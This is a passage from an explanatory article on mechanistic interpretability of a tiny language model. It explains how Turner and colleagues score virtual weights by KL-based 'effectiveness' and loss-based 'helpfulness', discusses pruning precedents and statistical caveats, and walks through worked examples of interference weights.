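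You can recognize a polysemantic feature because the texts that activate it most strongly fall into unrelated groups. Its outgoing weights serve several purposes at once, so a weight that helps on French text might hurt on program code, and its average effect could be near zero. In that case, the polysemantic feature contributes to the problem along with the narrow residual stream.

Features may also depend on the particular training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoders that differed only in random seed. Of about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 had a close match in the second run. About 7,600 of those were near-copies of single neurons, with input and output directions close to the neuron's. Transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately than a small selection of active neurons did, but the selected neurons, after a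 light correction, better preserved the model's predictions.

Those results come from much larger models, and there is some reason to doubt that they carry over. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of its neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share was 37.9% for the smallest and 21.5% for the largest. If the trend continues to smaller models, one with 2.9 million parameters would need a large share of its neurons on every token, which would make them a less sparse set of units. Still, it would be worthwhile to check any conclusion about a particular feature's weights by training a second transcoder from another seed.

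The heads could cause the problem in two ways. First, one head may do several unrelated jobs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) gives the example of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also help with acronyms and copying. Second, several heads may share one job. The same paper found that about a quarter of its learned attention units were spread over more than one head, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the components it extracted from attention layers usually spanned several heads. In the virtual weight model, a shared job would appear as moderate weights in several heads' tables, and no single weight would look important alone.

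Elhage and colleagues found that attention heads handling too many patterns make visible errors. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at", must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK weights relate "keep" only to "in" or "at", and the OV weights relate "keep" only to "mind" or "bay". No weight covers all three words, so the OV weight from "keep" to "bay" improves the prediction after "keep … at" and worsens it after "keep … in".

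None of these faults applies to the units of the Tokens→Logits family. Turner and colleagues hope the interference they found there will convince researchers regardless of which units they prefer.

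## Measuring how much each weight changes the output

Turner and colleagues score each of the 331 million virtual weights by how much the model's predictions would change if they set that weight alone to zero. They call this score the weight's effectiveness. It doesn't measure whether the predictions get better or worse, which takes a separate measurement. A weight's size is a poor substitute for this score because the weight's effect also depends on how often the source is active and how likely the target token already is.

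### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. If p holds the model's next-token probabilities with the weight in place and q holds them without it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is the average extra loss, in nats, from predicting with q when the next token follows p. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.51 nats. It is zero if the two lists are the same and positive otherwise. The formula does not include the true next token, so a harmful weight can score as high as a helpful one.

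Removing a weight takes away whatever it contributed to the logits. Write a for the list of those contributions, with one entry for each of the 4,096 possible next tokens. The new logits are z − a, and the softmax formula gives

KL(p‖q) = E_p[a] + ln E_p[exp(−a)]

where E_p is an average over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When a is small, the second term is approximately −E_p[a] plus half the variance of a. The averages cancel, which leaves

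KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Var_p(a) = ½ (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ)²)

The cancellation occurs because a quantity that starts at zero and can never be negative must be flat at its starting point, as Berman, Fu and colleagues point out in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026). They also note that KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) differ only in third-order and higher terms, so the estimate is the same in both directions.

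The same variance can be written as aᵀFa, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its other entries are −pᵢpⱼ. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the matrix is

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| token 2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| token 3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

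A weight that adds 1 to the logit of token 2 scores half of 0.16, or 0.08 nats. A weight that adds 1 to all three logits scores zero, because every row of the matrix sums to zero. The score should be zero, since only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

Averaging over the text gives the general definition:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa]

Here E is the average over every token in the dataset. The result is in nats for all six weight families, so a weight inside an attention head can be compared directly with one that connects to a logit.

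This kind of estimate would not work for the loss itself, because the loss compares the model's output with the true next token, and its slope is usually not zero. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, nudged the internal states of several language models and compared the results with two predictions, one from the slope and one from the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix predicted the KL divergence from the model's original output well when the nudges were large enough to have a measurable effect. It was much worse at predicting the change in the ordinary loss, which depends mostly on the slope.

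### Weights into a logit

Three families point directly at the logits: Tokens→Logits, Features→Logits and Tokens→OV→Logits. A weight w in any of them adds sw to a single logit j, where s is the activation of its source. For a token or position, s is 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. For a feature, s is its activation. For a path through an attention head, s is the source's entry in the moved-token list. The list a has only one non-zero entry, so the formula shrinks to

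effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) accounts for the rest of the model's effect on token j. If other paths have already made token j nearly impossible or nearly certain, the factor is close to zero, so even a large weight scores low.

Invented weights show how the formula behaves and where it goes wrong. Each weight's source is active, with s = 1, on 1% of tokens. On those tokens, the exact KL divergence is pⱼw + ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e⁻ʷ)). Both columns of results are averages over all tokens.

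| Weight | Probability of the target token | Effectiveness (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| −3 | 0.00001 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The second weight is three times as large as the first but scores about 1,800 times lower. Its score is still more than double the exact value, because a contribution of 3 is too large for an approximation that assumes small changes.

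For the third weight, the formula errs in the other direction and underestimates the effect. This weight lowers its target token's probability from about 0.0002 to 0.00001. The formula uses the probability measured with the weight in place, so it misses most of that reduction. Effectiveness therefore tends to understate strong negative weights into unlikely tokens, compared with positive weights of the same size. Both errors are far smaller than the gap with the first weight.

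Averaging over all tokens also gives higher scores to weights whose sources appear often. If a weight shifts the predictions by 0.1 nats whenever its source appears, but the source appears only once in a million tokens, the weight scores just 10⁻⁷.

### Weights into a feature

A weight into a transcoder feature affects the logits only by changing that feature's activation. If removing the weight changes the activation by Δf, and v is the list of the feature's weights to the logits, then a = vΔf and

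effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Δf² Var_p(v)]

The difficulty is in finding Δf. The usual shortcut is the gradient, which treats the feature as a straight line around its current value. An active feature then loses exactly sw, and an inactive one loses nothing. Turner and colleagues instead subtract sw from the feature's input and apply the JumpReLU again:

Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − sw)

Here f_pre is the feature's total input before the JumpReLU. They call this version counterfactual, since it works out what the activation would have been without the weight. The two methods can disagree badly, as these invented cases show for a feature with a threshold of 1:

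| Contribution of the weight (sw) | Input with the weight | Input without it | Counterfactual Δf | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 (off) | 3 (on) | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 (on) | −3.8 (off) | 1.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 (on) | 0.7 (off) | 1.2 | 0.5 |

In the first case, only the weight keeps the feature off, and its gradient is zero because the feature would stay off after a small change in the input. A gradient-based score would therefore be zero for the most successful inhibitors, a fault it shares with ERA and TWERA. In the second case, the drop estimated from the gradient is larger than the feature's activation. In the third, the estimate doesn't account for the feature falling below its threshold and shutting off completely.

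Turner and colleagues used the full variance. A version that takes less compute would add up pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)vⱼ² over the tokens and ignore the off-diagonal entries of F, but they found that it agreed less well with the measured changes in loss. With the three-token matrix above, it would give a feature that raised all the logits by 1 a score of 0.23 nats instead of zero.

### Weights into an attention score

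The QK family takes more work because attention proportions must add up to one, so changing one position's score changes the attention to all the others.

In the earlier example, a head on the last word of "the dog saw the" gives 0.5 of its attention to the first "the", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.3 to the final "the". Suppose that the QK weight from "the" to "dog" adds 0.69 to the score for "dog", after the division by 8. Its effect on the output follows in four steps:

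1. Removing the weight lowers the score for "dog" by 0.69. The softmax works with exponentials, and e to the power −0.69 is about one half, so the term for "dog" halves.
2. The sum of all the terms falls to r = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9 of its old value. Dividing by the new sum gives "dog" 0.11 of the attention, while the first "the" rises to 0.56 and the final one to 0.33.
3. Let vₖ be the list of amounts that the head would add to the logits if it gave all its attention to position k. These come from the Tokens→OV→Logits weights of the token and the position there. If v̄ is the average of these lists under the original attention, the QK weight contributes ((1 − r)/r)(v_dog − v̄) to the logits.
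4. The shift in attention also changes the inputs to the transcoder features, through the Tokens→OV→Features weights. Each active feature passes its change on to the logits, and this is added to the direct contribution.

As an example of the third step, suppose full attention to "dog" would add 4 to the logit of "barking" and the other two positions would add nothing. Then v̄ is 0.8 for "barking", and the QK weight contributes 0.11 × 3.2, or about 0.36. If "barking" has a probability of 0.1, the direct route alone scores about 0.006 nats on this token. If all three positions had the same effect on the logits, v_dog would equal v̄ and moving attention between them would not change the logits.

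Turner and colleagues make several approximations here to keep the calculation manageable. They assume that the shift in attention never switches a feature on or off. They handle each occurrence of a repeated token separately, although removing the weight from "the" to "the" would change two scores at once in this example. They also treat the features as independent of one another and of the direct route. If two features push the same logit in opposite directions, the formula adds up their separate effects, even though the real effects partly cancel. This is the roughest version of the method, and they use it for QK, the largest family, with 32% of all virtual weights.

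### Scoring every weight in one pass

Turner and colleagues used 2²⁹ (about 537 million) tokens of text. Removing the weights one at a time and rerunning the model on the full text each time would have taken about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ token predictions. Instead, they scored every weight in a single pass over the text, without computing gradients.

For weights into a logit, the approximation takes less computation than the exact KL divergence because the average E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)] does not contain w. At each token, the program adds s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) to a running total for each pair of source and target. At the end, it divides each total by the number of tokens and multiplies by w²/2. The program cannot factor w out of the exact KL divergence this way because w appears inside a logarithm and an exponential.

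The scores for weights into features do not split up either, since w is inside the JumpReLU. But removing an inactive source's weights changes nothing, so the program can skip them. On the direct path, the only active sources are the current token and position. Each has 4,096 weights into features, so the program evaluates only 8,192 of the 21 million Tokens→Features weights on each token. Paths through attention have more active sources, because a head can spread its attention over the whole context, and the researchers wrote specialised GPU code for them. The program can also divide the text among many processors and add up their totals.

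Of the 331,350,016 weights, about 15.9 million scored exactly zero. These include the QK weights from a position to a later one, of which there are about 2.1 million. A head attends only to the current position and earlier ones, so these weights are never used and could only score zero.

### Precedents in pruning

Researchers have ranked weights by a similar formula since about 1990, in order to make networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a parameter as the increase in training error from deleting it. Deleting every parameter in turn to measure this would have taken far too long, so they estimated it as

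saliency = ½ h u²

where u is the parameter's value and h is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. Effectiveness for a weight into a logit has the same form, with E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)] in place of h.

Le Cun and colleagues had to assume that training had finished, so that the slope of the error was zero. Measuring effectiveness does not require this assumption, because the KL divergence from the model's own output is always at its minimum before any weight is changed. This is useful here because the tiny model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

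The score still relies on their other two assumptions, that the error is nearly quadratic and that the effects of several deletions add up. The first fails for large weights, as in the invented examples above. To see how the second can fail, suppose that two weights are always active together and each add 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2. Where they are active, each weight scores 0.08 nats, but removing both gives a score of 0.32 nats, twice the sum of their separate scores.

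In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, Le Cun and colleagues found that the summed saliencies predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions. After that the predictions became inaccurate, partly because of such interactions and partly because the deleted parameters were larger.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that interactions between weights were strong in every network they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the second derivatives for all pairs of weights. After each deletion, it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. In a nine-weight network trained to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), it deleted the right weight from every starting point. Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size sometimes deleted a weight whose loss retraining could not repair.

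The same approach would be hard to use on the virtual weights. There are about 5 × 10¹⁶ of them, far too many to store. Adjusting the remaining weights would also produce a different model from the one Turner and colleagues want to describe.

More recent evidence supports multiplying the square of a weight by a Fisher term, as effectiveness does. Berman and colleagues pruned four small image classifiers, without retraining, using the size of each weight, its Fisher information, or a product of the two. Fisher information alone did worse than size in three of the four networks and about the same in the fourth. When they removed half the weights of a small vision transformer, it kept 29% of its original accuracy on a set of colour photographs if the weights were ranked by Fisher information alone, and more than 94% with every version of the product. Their simplest product is √I·|w|, where I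 is the weight's Fisher information. For weights into a logit, effectiveness is half the square of this product, so both would rank these weights in the same order.

They also found that recalculating the scores after each round of deletions helped, most clearly in the transformers. Turner and colleagues calculate their scores once, from the intact model, so the scores become less accurate as more weights are deleted.

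### Agreement with expected attribution

Effectiveness serves the same purpose as ERA and TWERA, the coactivation scores of Ameisen and colleagues. Those scores account for a weight's effect only up to the target feature, while effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions. A weight into a feature that hardly affects the output therefore has low effectiveness, even if the two units it connects often fire together.

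Turner and colleagues compared effectiveness with a version of expected attribution on about 27,000 weights and found the two quite similar. Part of the similarity follows from the algebra. For a weight into a logit, the gradient attribution to the target's probability is sw·pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and effectiveness multiplies that by ½sw before averaging. But the attribution score in this comparison already used the counterfactual calculation for weights into features, so the agreement does not show that the original ERA was sound.

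*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* advises against reading much into the change of metric. The researchers tried several related metrics and expect more progress from finding better units than from refining the metric.

### The objection from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory studies models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, argue that neural networks are models of this kind and that measures based on local curvature can therefore mislead. They compare two simple losses with two parameters each:

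L₁ = w₁² + w₂²

L₂ = w₁² w₂⁴

Both losses have a minimum at the origin. L₁ is an ordinary bowl, so if the tolerated loss becomes 10,000 times smaller, the area of parameter settings within the tolerance does too. For L₂ the area shrinks only tenfold, because the loss stays at zero along both axes. All the second derivatives of L₂ are zero at the origin, so a quadratic estimate would predict no effect from any change, even though moving both parameters together raises the loss. The local learning coefficient measures how fast the area shrinks, and is 1 for L₁ and ¼ for L₂.

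Turner and colleagues accept that effectiveness is based on the local, quadratic view that this theory was designed to correct. But they claim only that it scores one virtual weight at a time in one finished model, not that it recovers the shape of the loss around the model's parameters.

The objection is weak for a single weight into a logit. The curvature is s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is positive whenever the source is active, so the estimate can be inaccurate but isn't zero when the weight has an effect. The objection is stronger for groups of weights. Adding 1 to all 4,096 weights from "IN" to the possible next tokens would change those weights' individual scores but leave every prediction unchanged. Effectiveness therefore depends partly on the arbitrary zero point of each source's weights.

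A test on a much larger model suggests that quadratic estimates can still predict the effect of removal well. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. When they randomly shifted the parameters of an attention head or MLP by about 2.5% of their typical size, the Fisher estimate of the KL divergence was typically within 0.04% of the measured value.

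They then calculated a Fisher score for the output of each head and MLP by scaling that output up and down slightly. Across 148 training checkpoints, the score closely tracked the KL divergence from removing the component, with a typical rank correlation of 0.98 after allowing for general trends in training. Removing a component is a much larger change than the estimate strictly covers. The result is for whole components on one artificial task, and nobody has yet run the same check on single virtual weights in a model of that size.

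## Measuring whether a weight lowers or raises the loss

Turner and colleagues measure how much the loss rises when a single weight is removed, as in the toy-model work, to tell whether the weight improves or worsens the predictions. They average this rise over the text and call it the weight's helpfulness. A negative value means the weight is harmful.

### The exact change in loss

For a weight that points at a logit, the change follows from the softmax formula. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The loss on one token is ln Z minus the logit of the true next token. The weight w adds sw to the logit of its target token j, where s is the activation of its source. Removing the weight shrinks one term of Z, and the ratio of the new sum to the old one is

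Z′/Z = 1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))

If some other token comes next, the loss changes only through Z, by the logarithm of this ratio. For a positive weight the logarithm is negative, because the model no longer spends that probability on token j. If token j does come next, its own logit also falls by sw, which adds sw to the loss. Let y be 1 when token j comes next and 0 otherwise. Then

helpfulness(w) = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·y]

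Unlike effectiveness, this formula does not require the change to be small. It is also exact for paths through an attention head when a token occurs several times in the context, because all the occurrences contribute to the same logit and s can represent their total attention.

Take the weight of 1 from the last section, which points at a token with a probability of 0.2. Without the weight, that probability would be 0.084. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 nats whenever another token follows and raises it by 0.865 whenever this one does. The average depends on how often the token really follows:

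| How often the token follows | Helpfulness where the source is active (nats) | Effectiveness where the source is active (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.165 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.065 | 0.08 |
| 13.5% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5% | −0.085 | 0.08 |
| never | −0.135 | 0.08 |

The weight is helpful if the token follows more than about 13.5% of the time and harmful if it follows less often. This break-even point lies between the model's predicted probabilities without the weight (8.4%) and with it (20%). The weight's effectiveness is the same in every row.

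### Why a harmful weight needs a cause

The two measures are closely related. The exact KL divergence for this kind of weight is pⱼsw + ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), as in the last section. Adding pⱼsw to the helpfulness formula and taking it away again gives

helpfulness(w) = E[KL(p‖q)] + w·E[s(y − pⱼ)]

Effectiveness estimates the first term, which is never negative. The second term compares how often token j follows with the average probability the model gives it, counting each position in proportion to the source's activation. In the 5% row of the table, the terms are 0.065 and 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, which add up to −0.085.

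A positive weight can therefore be harmful only if the model overestimates its target token where the source is active, and a negative weight only if the model underestimates it. Even then, the mismatch must be large enough to outweigh the first term.

The second term is also −w times the slope of the loss with respect to w. If training could set each virtual weight freely, it would adjust the weight until the slope was zero. The second term would then be zero, helpfulness would equal the KL divergence, and every weight into a logit would be neutral or helpful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does not state this result, but it follows from the paper's formulas. It makes precise the remark by Olah and colleagues that interference weights would go away if one could fine-tune the written-out model.

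The argument is weaker for weights into features and attention scores. For a weight into a logit, the loss is a convex function of w with everything else fixed, so a point with zero slope is the lowest point. A weight into a feature can switch the feature on or off, so its loss curve may have several local minima. Training could settle at one where the loss is higher than at w = 0, and the weight would then be harmful despite having zero slope.

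Pruning researchers used the slope term long ago. In *Early Brain Damage*, Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann dropped the assumption of Le Cun and colleagues that training had finished, so that they could prune networks whose training stops early. Their estimate of how much deleting a weight raises the loss adds −w times the slope to the earlier formula, just as helpfulness does. When they removed half the weights and retrained, ranking weights by this estimate did worse than the original ranking on two of three small data sets. Adding a further term for the improvement each weight could still make with more training gave the best result on all three, though the gains were modest. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a more recent pruning method, also corrects for the slope because the slope may not be zero in practice.

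### A narrow stream or unfinished training

If the second term is zero, the model is calibrated for that source and target, meaning that on average it predicts the target token as often as the token appears. This kind of training should produce calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a simple adjustment could lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and that training should already have made it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument about rescaling a model's probabilities, provided that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and the optimization has reached a local minimum. The tiny model may meet neither condition.

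The model is not flexible enough to adjust every weight independently, because its residual stream is narrow. Each of the 4,096 direct weights from "IN" to the logits has its own mismatch between predicted and actual frequency. If this were the only path and the unembedding matrix were fixed, training could bring at most 256 combinations of these mismatches to zero. The others could remain however long training ran. Turner and colleagues are interested in this explanation, and they attribute the large weight from "IN" to "utions" to weight superposition, because nothing would make it large if training acted on the virtual weights directly.

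But the run also ended early, while the loss was still falling. Training starts from random parameters, so the virtual weights start at random values too, and the weights of a rare token receive few corrections. Some harmful weights may be leftovers that a longer run would have removed. Testing a converged model would separate the two causes, because any harmful weights into the logits that remained could not be due to unfinished training. One could also measure the same weights at several checkpoints to see whether the harm levels off or keeps shrinking.

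Even if training converged, slopes could also stay above or below zero for a reason unrelated to the width of the stream. The training recipe includes a weight-norm projection, a step that rescales the parameters to a set length, and this would have restricted the parameters if it continued throughout the run.

Some indirect evidence suggests that long training does not remove stray weights. Bricken and colleagues first suspected interference in a one-layer model with a training set of 100 billion tokens, according to their report on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. That is about a thousand times the text used here. But they did not measure whether any single weight raised the loss, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether stray weights do harm.

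The two causes may also be connected. The values pⱼ − y for all 4,096 tokens form the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and this gradient has to pass back through the unembedding matrix to reach the rest of the model. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95–99% of the gradient's length is lost in this step in several families of language model. They also trained eight models of about two billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the one with rank 32 reached after 11 billion. If a narrow output layer slows learning this much, a narrow stream would leave a model further from convergence at any given step, and the bottleneck would be part of the reason the run was too short.

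Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that reading. A low-rank output layer limits both what the model can predict and what it can learn from. Murugan separated the two effects in a model of 2.26 million parameters, close to the size of Turner and colleagues' model. Halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the validation loss by 0.059 nats, while halving the rank of the output layer raised it by 0.18. The part of the gradient that cannot reach the stream still trains the unembedding matrix, and removing it from that update in a smaller model raised the loss by 0.63 nats. The limit on what the model can predict therefore seems to matter more than slower learning, at least at this scale.

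Training for longer may not lead smoothly to a converged model either. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Why do small language models underperform?* that models with fewer than 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to develop degenerate internal representations late in training, and their performance drops. They attribute this to the same mismatch between a narrow hidden state and a large vocabulary. The tiny model has 256 dimensions, well within that range, but its vocabulary is also much smaller than usual.

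### The cost of the other families

For weights into a logit, the program can calculate helpfulness from the source's activation, the target's probability and the true next token, without rerunning the model. As with the exact KL divergence, it cannot move the weight w outside the average.

The other three families take much more work. Removing a weight into a feature changes the feature's activation, which shifts all 4,096 logits at once. If a is the list of contributions that disappear, the loss changes by

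a for the true next token + ln Σₖ pₖe^(−aₖ)

and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary for each weight at each token. A QK weight first changes the attention proportions, then everything the head carries, then possibly which features are active. These three families contain about 210 million weights, or 63% of the total. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness for selected weights only.

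Anthropic used the entire training set for the worked examples. For the model as a whole, they drew a random sample of 7,765 weights and averaged the measurement for each one over 1 billion tokens. They also drew a separate sample of 1,111 weights, spaced evenly over the logarithm of the effectiveness ranking to give more detail at the extremes, and measured these over 1 billion tokens too.

### Separating a small effect from noise

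These samples of text have to be long because a weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The invented weight of 1 helps on average if its token follows 20% of the time, but it makes the prediction worse the other 80% of the time. Turner and colleagues plotted the change in loss for individual weights in batches of 16,384 tokens. The changes were typically spread widely on both sides of zero, even for weights whose overall average was clearly positive.

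We can roughly estimate how much text is needed by supposing the model predicts the target token at the right rate. If the weight's effectiveness is ε, the average change in loss is then about ε, while the standard deviation from token to token is about √(2ε), which is far larger when ε is small. A 95% confidence interval will typically exclude zero only after about 7.7/ε tokens. The invented weight, active on 1% of tokens, has an effectiveness of 8 × 10⁻⁴, so it needs roughly 10,000 tokens. A weight with an effectiveness of 10⁻¹⁰ would need 77 billion. One billion tokens would typically be enough only for weights with an effectiveness of at least about 8 × 10⁻⁹, although a badly miscalibrated weight would need fewer tokens than this estimate.

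Turner and colleagues attached a 95% interval to each average, assuming that its error follows a normal distribution. They labelled a weight "not significant" if the interval included zero. Three things can go wrong with this test:

- A source that appears 100 times in a billion tokens supplies only 100 useful observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this kind for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.
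- Tokens from the same document are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows, for test questions that come in groups, that ignoring the grouping can make the intervals too narrow. The same would happen here if the calculation treated every token as a separate observation.
- Some results will be significant by chance. If all 7,765 sampled weights had an average effect of exactly zero, the test would still label about 194 of them harmful and as many helpful.

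With enough text, a weight can also pass the test with an effect too small to matter. The researchers therefore repeated the classification with a region of practical equivalence, a band from −δ to δ that counts as zero. A weight is positive if its whole interval lies above the band, negative if it lies below, and practically zero if it lies inside. Any other weight is uncertain. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes the same rule for Bayesian intervals.

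The result depends on the width of the band, so the researchers looked for a natural scale. Together, the virtual weights account for the 4.94-nat difference in test loss between the trained model and a model that gives all tokens equal probability. Divided evenly among 331 million weights, this difference is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per weight. With a band of that width, a weight whose interval ran from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁸ would be significantly helpful by the first test but uncertain by the second.

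Dividing the 4.94 nats evenly within each family gives a higher standard, from 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats for QK to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats for Features→Logits. The researchers also tried bands as wide as a ten-thousandth of the total, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴ nats. None of these figures is a true share of the model's performance, because the effects of separate weights are not additive.

### Removing one weight at a time

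Two weights can each be harmful and still be useful together. Suppose two weights are always active together, and each adds 1 to the logit of the same token when active. The model gives that token a probability of 20%, but it follows only 12% of the time. Removing either weight lowers the probability to 8.4%, which is closer to 12%, and the loss falls by 0.015 nats. Deleting every weight with negative helpfulness would remove both, which would lower the probability to 3.3% and raise the loss by 0.05 nats.

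Removing weights together can also lower the loss. When Arora and colleagues removed a set of weights from a toy network, the loss fell below the intact model's. They point out that a complete causal account of n components would require testing every subset, which takes 2ⁿ runs. That is impossible for 331 million virtual weights, so researchers have to check measurements of single weights by removing groups of them.

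Researchers also can't repair the transformer by deleting a harmful weight because, as Turner and colleagues note, removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, for example, setting a single −0.5 to zero raises the rank of the table from two to three. In the tiny model, removing one weight from the Tokens→Logits table would generally raise its rank from 256 to 257, one more than the residual stream can carry.

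## Reading single weights: four worked examples

The usual way to interpret a unit in a network is to list its largest weights and look for a theme. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* compares such lists with rankings of the same weights by effectiveness and by helpfulness, for the token "IN" and three transcoder features. Turner and colleagues also try keeping the weights in order of raw size but hiding those whose effectiveness or helpfulness is below a threshold. They think of this filtering as an attempt to produce a version of the model without its interference weights.

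### From "IN" to the end of ACETYLCHOLINE

The researchers took the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, from one of the all-caps academic titles in the training text. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Its logits are the sum of contributions from the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP. The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only token that all three score fairly highly.

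Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | "Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" | "E" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Attention | −2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| MLP | −1 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

A lead of 5 in the sum makes "E" about 148 times as likely as "ATION".

The direct path has two parts, the weights from the token "IN" and the weights from its position in the text. The largest weight from "IN" is to "utions", but "Mrs" ranks higher when the two parts are added together. The position's weights must therefore add more to "Mrs" than to "utions", although it is hard to see why any position in a text should make "Mrs" more likely.

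It is easy to invent a justification for each of these connections. "ATION" follows "IN" in DESTINATION, so that connection may well be useful on other words, though it is wrong for this one. Similarly, "ely" follows "in" in "genuinely". The weight from "IN" to "utions" could be a crude rule for INSTITUTIONS that skips the middle of the word, but it cannot have been useful on the training text, because "utions" never follows "IN" there.

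The formula for helpfulness gives the same answer. If the target token never comes next, the formula reduces to

helpfulness(w) = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw)))]

where s is 1 on the token "IN" and 0 elsewhere. For any positive w, this is the average of logarithms of numbers no greater than one, so it must be negative. Unlike most weights, this one hurts whenever it has any effect, so its sign is not in doubt.

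However, the weight does little harm. Its effectiveness is about three orders of magnitude below that of the best weights from "IN". On each occurrence of "IN", the weight can raise the loss by at most −ln(1 − pⱼ), which is about the probability that the model gives to "utions". Other paths keep that probability low, so removing them could make the weight more harmful.

Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight of its kind that anyone has demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Someone ranking weights by raw size would have listed it first among the things the model had learned about "IN".

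### Why the sorted list looks sensible

When the researchers sort the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" is no longer among the top tokens, and "E" rises to second place. "T" ranks first, and it is more likely than "E" to follow "IN". The top tokens are now all in capitals, which fits the text where "IN" tends to appear, and each makes a pronounceable continuation. Filtering by effectiveness or helpfulness also leaves upper-case continuations at the top.

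Effectiveness varies far more widely than raw weight. The raw weights from "IN" roughly follow a normal distribution, and the median weight is about a third the size of the largest. Effectiveness is roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. It spans ten orders of magnitude, and the median is about 1/10,000 of the maximum.

Differences in raw size probably explain little of that 10,000-fold gap. Effectiveness depends on the square of the weight, so a threefold difference in size makes only a ninefold difference in effectiveness. The frequency of "IN" cannot affect the order, because all these weights have the same source. Most of the gap must come from the probability of the target token, which depends on the whole model, not just this weight.

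A sensible-looking list is therefore weak evidence that the weights on it are useful. Even if the weights from "IN" were pure noise and the rest of the model predicted well without them, sorting by effectiveness would still bring likely continuations such as "T" and "E" towards the top, because those tokens have substantial probabilities. Helpfulness is better evidence because it depends on which token actually came next. For the top few weights from "IN", the rankings by effectiveness and helpfulness largely agree.

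Across all the weights from "IN", raw size is only weakly related to helpfulness. The relationship between effectiveness and helpfulness is much clearer. At low effectiveness, helpfulness stays close to zero. As effectiveness rises, the weights split into a helpful branch and a harmful one, and the helpful branch extends further. The distribution of effectiveness is a single broad hump with no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so anyone who filters by effectiveness has to choose the threshold.

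### A feature for Chinese text

Ranking weights by raw size can also give the right answer immediately. One of the transcoder's features responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights to the logits are those for the East Asian full stop and fragments of Chinese characters.

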